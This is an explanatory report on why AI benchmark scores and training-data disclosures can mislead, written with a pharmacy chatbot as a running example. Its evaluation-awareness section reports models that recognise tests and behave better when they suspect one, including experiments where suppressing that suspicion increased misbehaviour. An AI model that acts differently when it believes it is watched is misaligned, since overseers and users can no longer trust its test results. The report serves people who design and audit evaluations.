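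Developers say little about how far their training data overlaps with test questions, so outsiders have few direct measurements of the effect on scores. In a related experiment for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data, some of it from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Training on similar questions isn't contamination in the strict sense, but the result shows how far a score can rise without a matching rise in general ability.

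Arena, the company that now runs the website, objects that the result does not apply to its own rankings, because those come from human votes, while ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model. This is a fair defence of the website, but it doesn't help a testing lab, whose scorecard is likely to use a fixed set of questions and an automatic grader.

### Sealed tests and NIST's programme

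A sealed test set consists of questions that developers cannot see before or after the test. In July 2026, NIST began a programme of such tests called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's road map (2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot get, with a task to perform on it, and receive measurements of how well leading models do. Model providers submit models and learn how those models compare with others on the same data. NIST protects both kinds of submission as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

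NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tasks:

| Task | What the model does | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Judges whether an image from a quantum device shows one dot, two dots or none | 641 | Mean squared error against experts' labels |
| Human genome variants | Checks a set of reported genetic variants against an image of that part of the genome | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates (false alarms and misses) |
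| Public safety events | Decides whether three frames from a video show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted sum of the same two error rates |

The programme is still small. It started with results from one model, and the overview names only "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, from a very limited number of extra tests and models to a small number, then a large number, then continuous growth. The phases have no dates because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on who takes part. NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August, but it does not seem to have publicised results for any other model by early December 2026.

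The tables in NIST's *AITE Test Results* give each score's 95% confidence interval, so readers can see whether two models really differ. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* also warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. That warning matters for accuracy scorecards because all three AITE tasks involve interpreting images rather than answering factual questions.

The pharmacy chain could in principle become a data provider. It would give NIST real customers' questions with checked answers, and learn which models handle them best without showing the questions to any developer. To learn how well its own chatbot does, with its leaflets and filters, it would also have to submit the chatbot for testing.

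The main drawback of sealing a test is that outsiders can't check the questions for errors. When a public benchmark has a wrong answer in its key, someone usually notices and complains, but mistakes in a sealed key can go on lowering good models' scores without anyone outside knowing. The lab can have a second group of experts check the key in confidence, report how many mistakes they found, and publish a batch of questions after each round. It then has to replace every published batch, which is expensive if each question takes a pharmacist half an hour to write and check.

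A secret test can also leak when the lab uses it, because questions sent through an API reach the developer, and the lab can rely only on the developer's promise not to keep them. A cautious lab would use such questions once. Data providers could also leak the test, because they know the answers and may have dealings with developers.

Testers can use fresh questions instead of secret ones. The operators of Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena, argued in their policy that a constant stream of new questions from users makes contamination less of a problem (LMArena, 2025). Fresh questions leave no fixed set to memorise, but scores from different months are then based on different questions.

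### Publishing the best of several tries

Keeping questions secret or writing new ones doesn't stop a developer from taking a test several times. Suppose it submits ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the variant's true accuracy plus or minus some luck, and the highest of ten will usually be a lucky one. If the luck is independent and normally distributed, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The pharmacy's test of 1,000 questions had a standard error of just over 1.2 points, so the developer would gain about 1.9 points on average without improving the model.

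| Variants tried | Average gain, in standard errors | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.7 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain, so a rule limiting developers to five would help less than it seems to.

These figures are too high for variants that resemble one another. Such variants tend to get the same questions right, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together on a fixed set of questions. If their scores have a correlation of r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found a typical correlation of 0.46 between the scores of five variants of a small open model, which would cut the gain from ten variants from 1.9 points to 1.4. The scores gave two benchmarks equal weight. If Yang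 and Chen had pooled all the questions instead, the correlation would have been about 0.90 and the gain would have appeared to be only 0.6 points, because the larger benchmark has more than ten times as many questions as the smaller one and would dominate the pooled score. An auditor therefore has to calculate the correlation using the same score as the leaderboard.

Nobody outside the developer normally knows how many variants it tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden tries it would take before luck could explain a given lead over a rival. They applied this method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that only three of the gaps were statistically significant even if the developer had tried just one model. One of those three gaps supported a claim to third place, but would no longer do so if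 the developer had tried three variants.

Luck inflates the top score in a ranking even when every developer submits one model and hides nothing, because the model in first place has probably scored above its true ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than that. They also estimate that 13 of the 173 models belong in the leading group, and the benchmark can't be used to determine which of them is best.

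They also checked the correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. A lab can apply the same idea without special statistics by picking the winner on one set of questions and publishing that model's score on another. If the lab has to split its existing questions in half, the standard error on each half is about 1.4 times as large as on the full set.

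### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of hidden variants comes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and that Google had ten private models on the site in early 2025. The site did not publish the scores of variants that a developer chose not to release.

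To see how much this could raise a developer's score, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the complaint, because a developer that sees both scores can keep the higher one.

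The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in a summary but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena says these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests, and an 11-point lead just under 52%.

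Arena seems closer to the truth on this point. The intervals for the two identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With that error, luck alone would give the best of ten identical variants an advantage of about 16 points. Any larger gain would have to come from real differences between variants, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also says the bias disappears as new votes come in, but if the lucky early votes stay in the total, half the bias remains when the number of votes has doubled.

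Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Singh and several of the other authors work at Cohere Labs, and Cohere's models compete on the site, while Arena's business depends on trust in its rankings. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who was not a party to the dispute, was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the unpublished scores. In his view, unpublished scores encourage developers to game the system and hide how consistently those developers build good models.

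The site changed its rules in response, but it did not end private testing. From May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the site marked its scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drops the ten-model threshold and marks the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove most of the luck from a score, but developers may still test several variants and withdraw the weak ones, so readers can't see how many tries a score took.

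Singh and colleagues want every submitted score to become permanent and public. NIST has chosen roughly this rule for AITE and says it will post results for all submitted systems, naming the organisations behind them. But a developer that fears a bad result may not submit at all, or may submit only at the end, when it is too late to fix much. A lab that buys access like any other customer avoids this problem because it chooses the version itself. When the developer chooses the version, the lab should ask how many versions the developer tried on the same questions and print the answer beside the score.

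### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Tests often look artificial because the questions are unusually neat or the situation is too obviously a temptation. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives risky advice in 4% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 25% of the lab's conversations as tests, the lab will measure a rate of 3%. If it recognises 90%, the lab will measure 0.4% and might well give the chatbot a top grade for safety.

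Researchers have measured models' awareness of being tested in different ways, with very different results. The most direct way is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 83% overall and 95% for tasks in which the model acts on its own.

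These figures measure what a model can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it detects unprompted. The figures also depend on the choice of transcripts. In one comparison, every model rated real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the identity of the model in the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings.

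Another method is to count how often a model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before answering. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% of cases over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Differences between the tests may explain much of the gap. A model can also notice a test without mentioning it, so these counts are probably too low.

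A developer can also look inside the model for signs that it is aware of being tested. Anthropic used a method that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in a sample of real conversations. The descriptions may contain mistakes, but mistakes alone would not easily explain so large a gap between tests and real use.

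Recognising a test affects a model's score only if the model then acts differently, and there is less evidence that it does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on suspecting a test, though suppressing parts of a model may also damage it in other ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition score therefore doesn't prove that a model's test results are wrong. Recognition can also make a model look worse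 than it is, since a model may behave worse in a simulation because it concludes that nothing there has real consequences.

Evaluators are nonetheless worried. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios in July 2026 that models were cheating more and learning when they were under evaluation, so testers have to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would behave elsewhere. Chan thinks this could contribute to "full-blown AI doom scenarios" if nobody fixes it. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Declining was the right decision, and more useful to readers than a reassuring number. Developers have begun to add similar warnings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability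 across settings, and that readers should also consider its findings on evaluation awareness.

A lab can make its tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write its own version of the last answer, and labelled the results automatically. This brings a test closer to ordinary use but doesn't make it identical. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after replacing up to nine messages at the end of a conversation. The method also requires a large store of users' conversations, which developers have but outside labs generally don't, and it raises privacy problems when the conversations are about medicine.

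The pharmacy's lab is in a better position than most, because the chain can give it real questions from the chatbot's log with names and addresses removed. The lab can type them into the public website at ordinary times, spelling mistakes included. Test awareness also distorts a test of facts less than a test of conduct, because a model that never learned the right dose can't supply it even when it picks up signs of a test. A scorecard therefore needs a warning on its safety and honesty columns more than on its factual accuracy column.

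### Products that change and tests that become too easy

Even a correct score describes only the version of a product that the lab tested, and customers may soon be using a different one. GPT-5.6 went live on 9 July 2026, according to Forkast, a trade publication. By August OpenAI was publishing new safety results for an update to it. A lab that tested ChatGPT in July and took two months to write its report would have described a product that had since changed.

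A model's behaviour can change a lot from one version to the next. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during development). The newer model may have detected fewer tests, or mentioned fewer of those it detected. Either way, a lab that applied the GPT-5.5 result to GPT-5.6 would have been badly wrong.

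A model's name doesn't always identify the version that was tested. In April 2025, Chatbot Arena ranked a version of Llama 4 that Meta had customised to please human voters. The site's operators said afterwards that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the public version of a model turns out to differ from the tested one, Arena now removes the model from its ranking until it can test the public version.

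Sometimes more than one model answers under a single name. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the website DeepLearning.AI, explains that when safeguards flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's programming tool, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The tool recorded the switch in a log separate from the answer. The API refused flagged requests unless the tester had turned on a fallback to the older model. Testers had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the mix of models that customers would get. Either choice is reasonable, but labs that chose differently would publish different scores for "Claude Fable 5".

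Tests need version labels as well. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a new way of scoring how reliably models use a computer's command line. Many models moved on the leaderboard when Arena introduced it, though the models had not changed. Arena is recalculating older scores with the new method, which is the right remedy when a lab has kept the original answers.

The label for the pharmacy's chatbot might read: "Website version, search on, default settings; tested 3 to 5 March; question set 2, grader version 4; valid until 3 June, or until the company changes the model, instructions, filters or leaflets." The last part combines an expiry date with triggers for retesting, which should also include new medical guidance. An expiry date is simple and needs no cooperation, but some products change several times in three months. Triggers address this only if the lab hears about each change,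 and the pharmacy may not know when its supplier has altered the underlying model.

The lab can watch for unannounced changes by asking the chatbot the same 200 questions every month. Suppose 12 answers go from right to wrong and 2 go from wrong to right. If the chatbot's accuracy had stayed the same, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time, so the lab should withdraw the score and repeat the full test. The company will gradually learn the monthly questions, so the lab should keep them separate from those it uses for the published score.

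A test can also stop being valid because models have become too good at it. Suppose one chatbot gets 1% of questions wrong and another gets 2% wrong. On a test of 400 questions, the second will do at least as well as the first about 15% of the time, despite having twice the error rate. The lab can write harder questions, but these may be less typical of what customers ask. Scores on the new test also won't be comparable with scores on the old one unless the lab runs both tests on the same models for at least one round.

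Harder tests can be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Questions about medicines are much cheaper, but the lab still has to pay for new ones and for every retest. If the company under test pays for each retest, the lab has a reason to set short expiry dates, so it should fix the dates and triggers before it knows the score.

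## Checking the origin of training data from records and disclosures

To find out whether the developer of the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot had permission to use the medical textbooks in its training data, a lab has to begin with the developer's records and public statements, because an accuracy score can't show this. The lab can also look for traces of particular texts in the model.

### What provenance covers

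Provenance covers several questions, and a developer may have good records on one and none on another.

| Question | Useful records | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Lists of sources, invoices, logs of web crawling | Whether the list is complete |
| Who held the rights, and did they consent? | Licences, contracts, records of opt-outs | Whether a supplier owned what it sold |
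| Does it include personal data? | Privacy reviews, filter settings | What the filters missed |
| How did the developer process it? | Code, filtering rules | Whether the developer ran that code on this data |
| Did other models generate any of it? | Generation logs, those models' terms of use | What the other models learned from |

Documents are most useful for data that the developer bought. A lab can read a contract with a medical publisher and see whether it allows training. Documents are much less useful for showing that the developer disclosed every source. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking whether the developer used the data it disclosed from checking whether it disclosed all the data it used. The second check is much harder, because an outsider doesn't know which missing source to look for.

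When a developer trains on data generated by another company's model, often called synthetic data, checking the data's origin involves that company too. Suppose the developer had a rival's model write 100,000 practice answers about medicines. The rival's terms may forbid this, as OpenAI's do for anyone building a competing model. The rival's model may also have been trained on pirated textbooks, but the developer's own records would show only how it obtained the answers.

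With inside access, a lab could check the data itself, for example by drawing 300 random documents from the training set and tracing each one to a licence, a contract or the public domain. Even if all 300 check out, up to 1% of the training set could still be unlicensed, by the rule of 3/n. In a set of a billion documents, that is ten million. The lab should also check invoices and crawling logs against the list of sources to look for data that the developer left out. Neither check would find a collection that someone had deleted, along with its records, before the lab arrived.

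The pharmacy's own data is easier to check, because its database may hold a few hundred leaflets and the lab can look up the rights to each. But a pharmacy chain is unlikely to get its lab access to the company that developed the model, so the lab will mostly depend on certificates, published indexes and the disclosures that some laws now require to check the model's data.

### The Fairly Trained certificate

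Fairly Trained, the nonprofit that certifies models whose makers had consent for their data, works from written submissions. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, all of a model's training data has to fall into one of four categories:

- data that someone with the necessary rights gave the developer for training, under a contract;
- data under an open licence that suits the use;
- data in the public domain worldwide;
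- data that the developer fully owns.

The same rule covers any outside model the company builds on and any model that generates its synthetic data, so the company can't avoid the rule by training on a less careful rival's output. The company also needs robust processes for checking what rights its suppliers hold to their data and for recording which data went into each training run.

An applicant for Fairly Trained certification fills in a short online form, then sends a full written submission with a fee of $150 to $500, depending on the applicant's revenue. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. Successful applicants pay an annual fee that rises from $500 (for companies with revenue below $100,000) to $6,000 (for those above $10 million). Fairly Trained re-evaluates the certificate every year.

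Fairly Trained's published process doesn't include inspecting the data or testing the model. A careful reviewer could notice a contract that doesn't cover training, but would probably miss a dataset that the applicant left out or a supplier that sold rights it didn't own. The fees wouldn't pay for much more checking. The largest applicants pay $6,500 in their first year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 or more.

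Fairly Trained also gets most of that money only if the applicant passes, which gives it a small financial reason to approve. But its supporters include the Society of Composers & Lyricists and the Artists Rights Society, which would presumably object to careless approvals.

A licence from a record label or a stock image library counts as consent, so a company can earn the certificate even if nobody asked the individual artists. None of the certificate's requirements concerns personal data.

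In December 2025, Fairly Trained listed 13 certified companies and models. Twelve work in music or other audio, and the thirteenth, KL3M, offers language models for businesses. None of the large chatbot developers was on the list. A music company can license a catalogue from a few labels, but a general chatbot is usually trained on a vast number of web pages with almost as many owners.

Fairly Trained also certifies individual models inside a larger product, such as an image generator that combines three models trained on different data. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* requires companies with this kind of certificate to tell users which parts of the product it covers and which it doesn't. The first two companies certified this way were the music platform Jen, for its audio models, and Kits AI, for its voice and instrument models. Buyers can use this statement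 to check what a product's badge covers, since it may apply to only one of the product's models.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT rate large developers, whether or not they apply, on 100 indicators of how much they tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) includes 20 indicators about data: 12 on how the developer acquired it, three on processing, and five on properties such as its size and mix of languages. One of the 20 covers the five largest sources of licensed data. A company that disclosed nothing about its data could still score 80, so a reader interested in provenance should look at those 20 indicators separately.

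The 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it, and the only one to give outside bodies such as auditors access to it.

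Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosures about the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Business customers probably ask for this information, and some are large enough to insist on it.

The index measures what developers disclose, not whether the disclosures are true or whether the developers had a right to the data. A developer could earn the point for licensed data by naming five publishers, even if one of the contracts didn't cover training. It could also earn points for describing a collection of pirated books. xAI's score of 14 shows that the company disclosed little about its data, not that the data was worse than other developers' data.

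Comparisons between years are also difficult, because the method changed twice:

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | Original 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six | Revised 100 | 41 |

In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports for the first time and could include information they had never published. They disclosed new information for 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 the team replaced some indicators and made others stricter, so a company could lose points even if it repeated its 2024 disclosures word for word.

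The mix of companies also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they know where their disclosures are and partly because companies willing to write one are probably more open anyway. Mistral fell from 55 to 18 in the year it stopped writing its own report. But Anthropic also stopped and lost only five points, while Meta kept writing its own and fell from 60 to 31. Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less, regardless of who wrote the reports. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

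Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. Another member of the team reviewed Klyman's contributions. Labs should make this kind of disclosure. The models in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, are now old, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

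UL Solutions sells its own transparency score. Its *AI Model Transparency Marketing Claim Verification* outlines a 100-point scheme that mainly covers how a company describes its datasets, its system's architecture and user consent. A product that scores above 50 can get a rating from Silver to Diamond, and Lenovo was the first maker of AI PCs to earn a Diamond. Companies ask for this rating to support their marketing, so readers are unlikely to hear about low scores.

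### What the law makes developers publish

Two laws now require public summaries of training data: the European Union's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013).

| | EU AI Act | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians |
| In force | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones | 1 January 2026 |
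| Format | A standard template | None; a "high-level summary" on the developer's website |
| Enforcement | The European Commission, since 2 August 2026 | No named agency; probably the state attorney general |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Up to $2,500 per violation |

The EU's template for summarizing training content is a six-page form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that its central part has separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, data collected from websites, users' data, synthetic data and other sources. The final part covers how the developer respected opt-outs by rights holders and removed illegal content. Developers of free open-source models also have to publish the summary, although the AI Act excuses most of them from other paperwork.

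AB 2013 similarly requires developers to disclose the data's sources and approximate size, how they processed it, whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data, and whether they bought or licensed the datasets. An early draft required "a description" of the data, but legislators reduced this to a high-level summary after industry objections. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level".

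The law may apply to more companies than the big developers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify someone else's model to check whether the law covers them. A pharmacy chain that retrained a rented model on its customers' conversations and offered it in California might have to publish its own summary.

Neither law gives authors a direct answer about whether a model was trained on their work. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary may give her a dataset and a collection period to check, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Shen and colleagues argue that she would need at least a yes-or-no answer about her drawing, and even then she would have to trust the developer unless someone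 could check the answer against the data.

### How far developers have complied

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries that followed the EU's template. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded all five on up to 242 points of detail:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
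|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Microsoft's answer to whether it had trained on public data was that it follows the relevant privacy laws. The F may be slightly unfair, because Microsoft never labelled the document as its official summary. Bria's good grade was easier to get than the others, because Bria trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires little detail.

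As with the transparency index, these grades show how well each developer filled in the form. The two evaluators scored correctness, among other qualities, but could judge it only from the documents. The second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of grading separately, so the lack of recorded disagreement is not strong evidence that the method is reliable.

The search took place before the Commission could fine anyone, so it is a poor guide to the current situation. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may matter more than the form, because an employee or a data supplier may know about a source that a summary leaves out.

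A later study found that ordinary developers rarely mention the Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than four million documentation pages on Hugging Face in September 2026 and found that 1,394 of them, or 0.033%, mentioned it in a relevant way. Most mentions were short statements about who was responsible for complying, with little on how to comply. The problem is smaller than the figure suggests, because many of those projects have no duties under the Act and a developer can comply without naming it. But some developers clearly misunderstand the law. One claimed an exemption because its model fell below a computing threshold that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

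Most of the large developers published a summary of their training data in California. Shen and colleagues describe OpenAI's as short and general, and Google's as similarly brief, covering all its generative AI services, from search to YouTube. Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three summaries is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

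Food labels show what can happen when nobody checks disclosures. Shen and colleagues cite a random sample from 1994 in which the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of sampling. After a law required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, partly because a company risks less by declaring too much than too little. An AI developer similarly risks little by stating that its data "may include" copyrighted works, which is almost certainly true, but an author can't learn from that statement whether a particular book was used.

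### Errors that begin before the developer

Even an honest and careful developer can publish a wrong summary, because the labels on the datasets it downloads are often missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, led by Shayne Longpre, audited the licences of widely used AI datasets in 2023. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite its finding that more than 70% of the datasets it checked on Hugging Face and GitHub had no licence listed. The initiative also found error rates above 50% in the licences given by hosting sites.

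Other studies that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite suggest the problem is widespread. In one, only 27.6% of datasets on Hugging Face declared a licence that software could read. In another, only 3.47% of 11,682 popular datasets had a documentation page that described the source data. Data without a licence label may still be lawful, since the creator may have given the terms elsewhere, but the lack of a label doesn't give anyone permission to use it.

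A developer can mislead readers about its training data even if it copies every licence label accurately, because the labels themselves may be wrong. Suppose someone copies patients' questions and doctors' answers from a medical forum and uploads them under an open licence without owning the rights. A researcher then merges them with 19 other datasets, and a developer trains a model on the result. In any collection of 20 datasets, if each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%.

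Fairly Trained's second category, data under an open licence, is only as reliable as the licence label. A lab that checks such data should trace a sample back to the person who created it, not just to the page where the developer downloaded it.

### Why developers keep their data secret

Developers mainly argue that their choice of data is a trade secret. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law would give competitors a "roadmap" to its training methods and violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. xAI also said the law leaves unclear how consumers would benefit.

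A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. According to PPC Land, the judge found that xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

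California told the appeals court that the law serves an important public interest in transparency, and Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that without such laws a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. The group LawAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing, but those summaries are so general that they probably revealed very little, so they are only limited evidence that disclosure doesn't harm companies. IBM is a better example because it has disclosed far more and remains in business, although it doesn't compete with xAI for chatbot users.

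The trade-secret argument is fairly strong for filtering code and exact data mixtures, which can take many expensive experiments to get right. It is weaker for the names of sources and the existence of licences. xAI has a point about consumers, because few people choosing a chatbot would read a list of datasets. Journalists, researchers, rights holders and testing labs are more likely to read one.

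Developers are less likely to mention another reason for secrecy, which is that a truthful summary can help a copyright owner sue them. AB 2013 carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, while Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. Higher penalties would help only if someone could find out that a summary was incomplete.

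Some proposals would require much more detail. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work in the training data, and a US bill that would make developers publish a record of the data they use. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents software that automatically produces verifiable documentation while a model trains, which would make the records harder to alter afterwards. If a dataset's licence information were wrong, the software would still record the error.

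Confidential inspection would address most of the trade-secret objection. A lab could examine the data and the contracts under a non-disclosure agreement and publish only its conclusion, such as "We traced 300 randomly chosen documents from the training set to valid licences. The developer supplied the set, and we could not confirm that it was complete." This conclusion would give competitors almost nothing to copy. Confidential inspection would do less to ease the fear of lawsuits, because a court might order the lab to hand over its notes.

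## Testing a model for what it was trained on

Suppose a medical publisher suspects that the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot was trained on one of the publisher's textbooks, and the model's developer won't show anyone its data or records. The testing lab can then examine only the model. It can measure how well the model predicts the book's text, look for marks that the publisher hid in the text before releasing it, or test whether the model will reproduce whole passages. Positive results from some of these methods are much stronger evidence than from others, but a negative result from any of them proves little.

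### Membership inference and its false positives

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training on a text usually raises the probabilities of its tokens. Most tests therefore calculate the model's loss on the text:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

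Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better. The simplest test classifies a text as training data if its loss is below a threshold.

A model can have a low loss on a textbook it was not trained on. A table of standard doses, for example, is easy to predict for any model that has learned from other textbooks. The publisher therefore needs to know the test's false positive rate, which is the chance of a positive result when the developer did not use the book.

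Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody outside the developer can work out the false positive rate. They imagine a developer that collects the book with its other data, then tosses a coin to decide whether to remove it. The false positive rate is the share of models trained without the book that would still fall below the threshold. To measure it, the lab would have to train such models itself, but it doesn't have the rest of the training data, the developer's exact method or the money.

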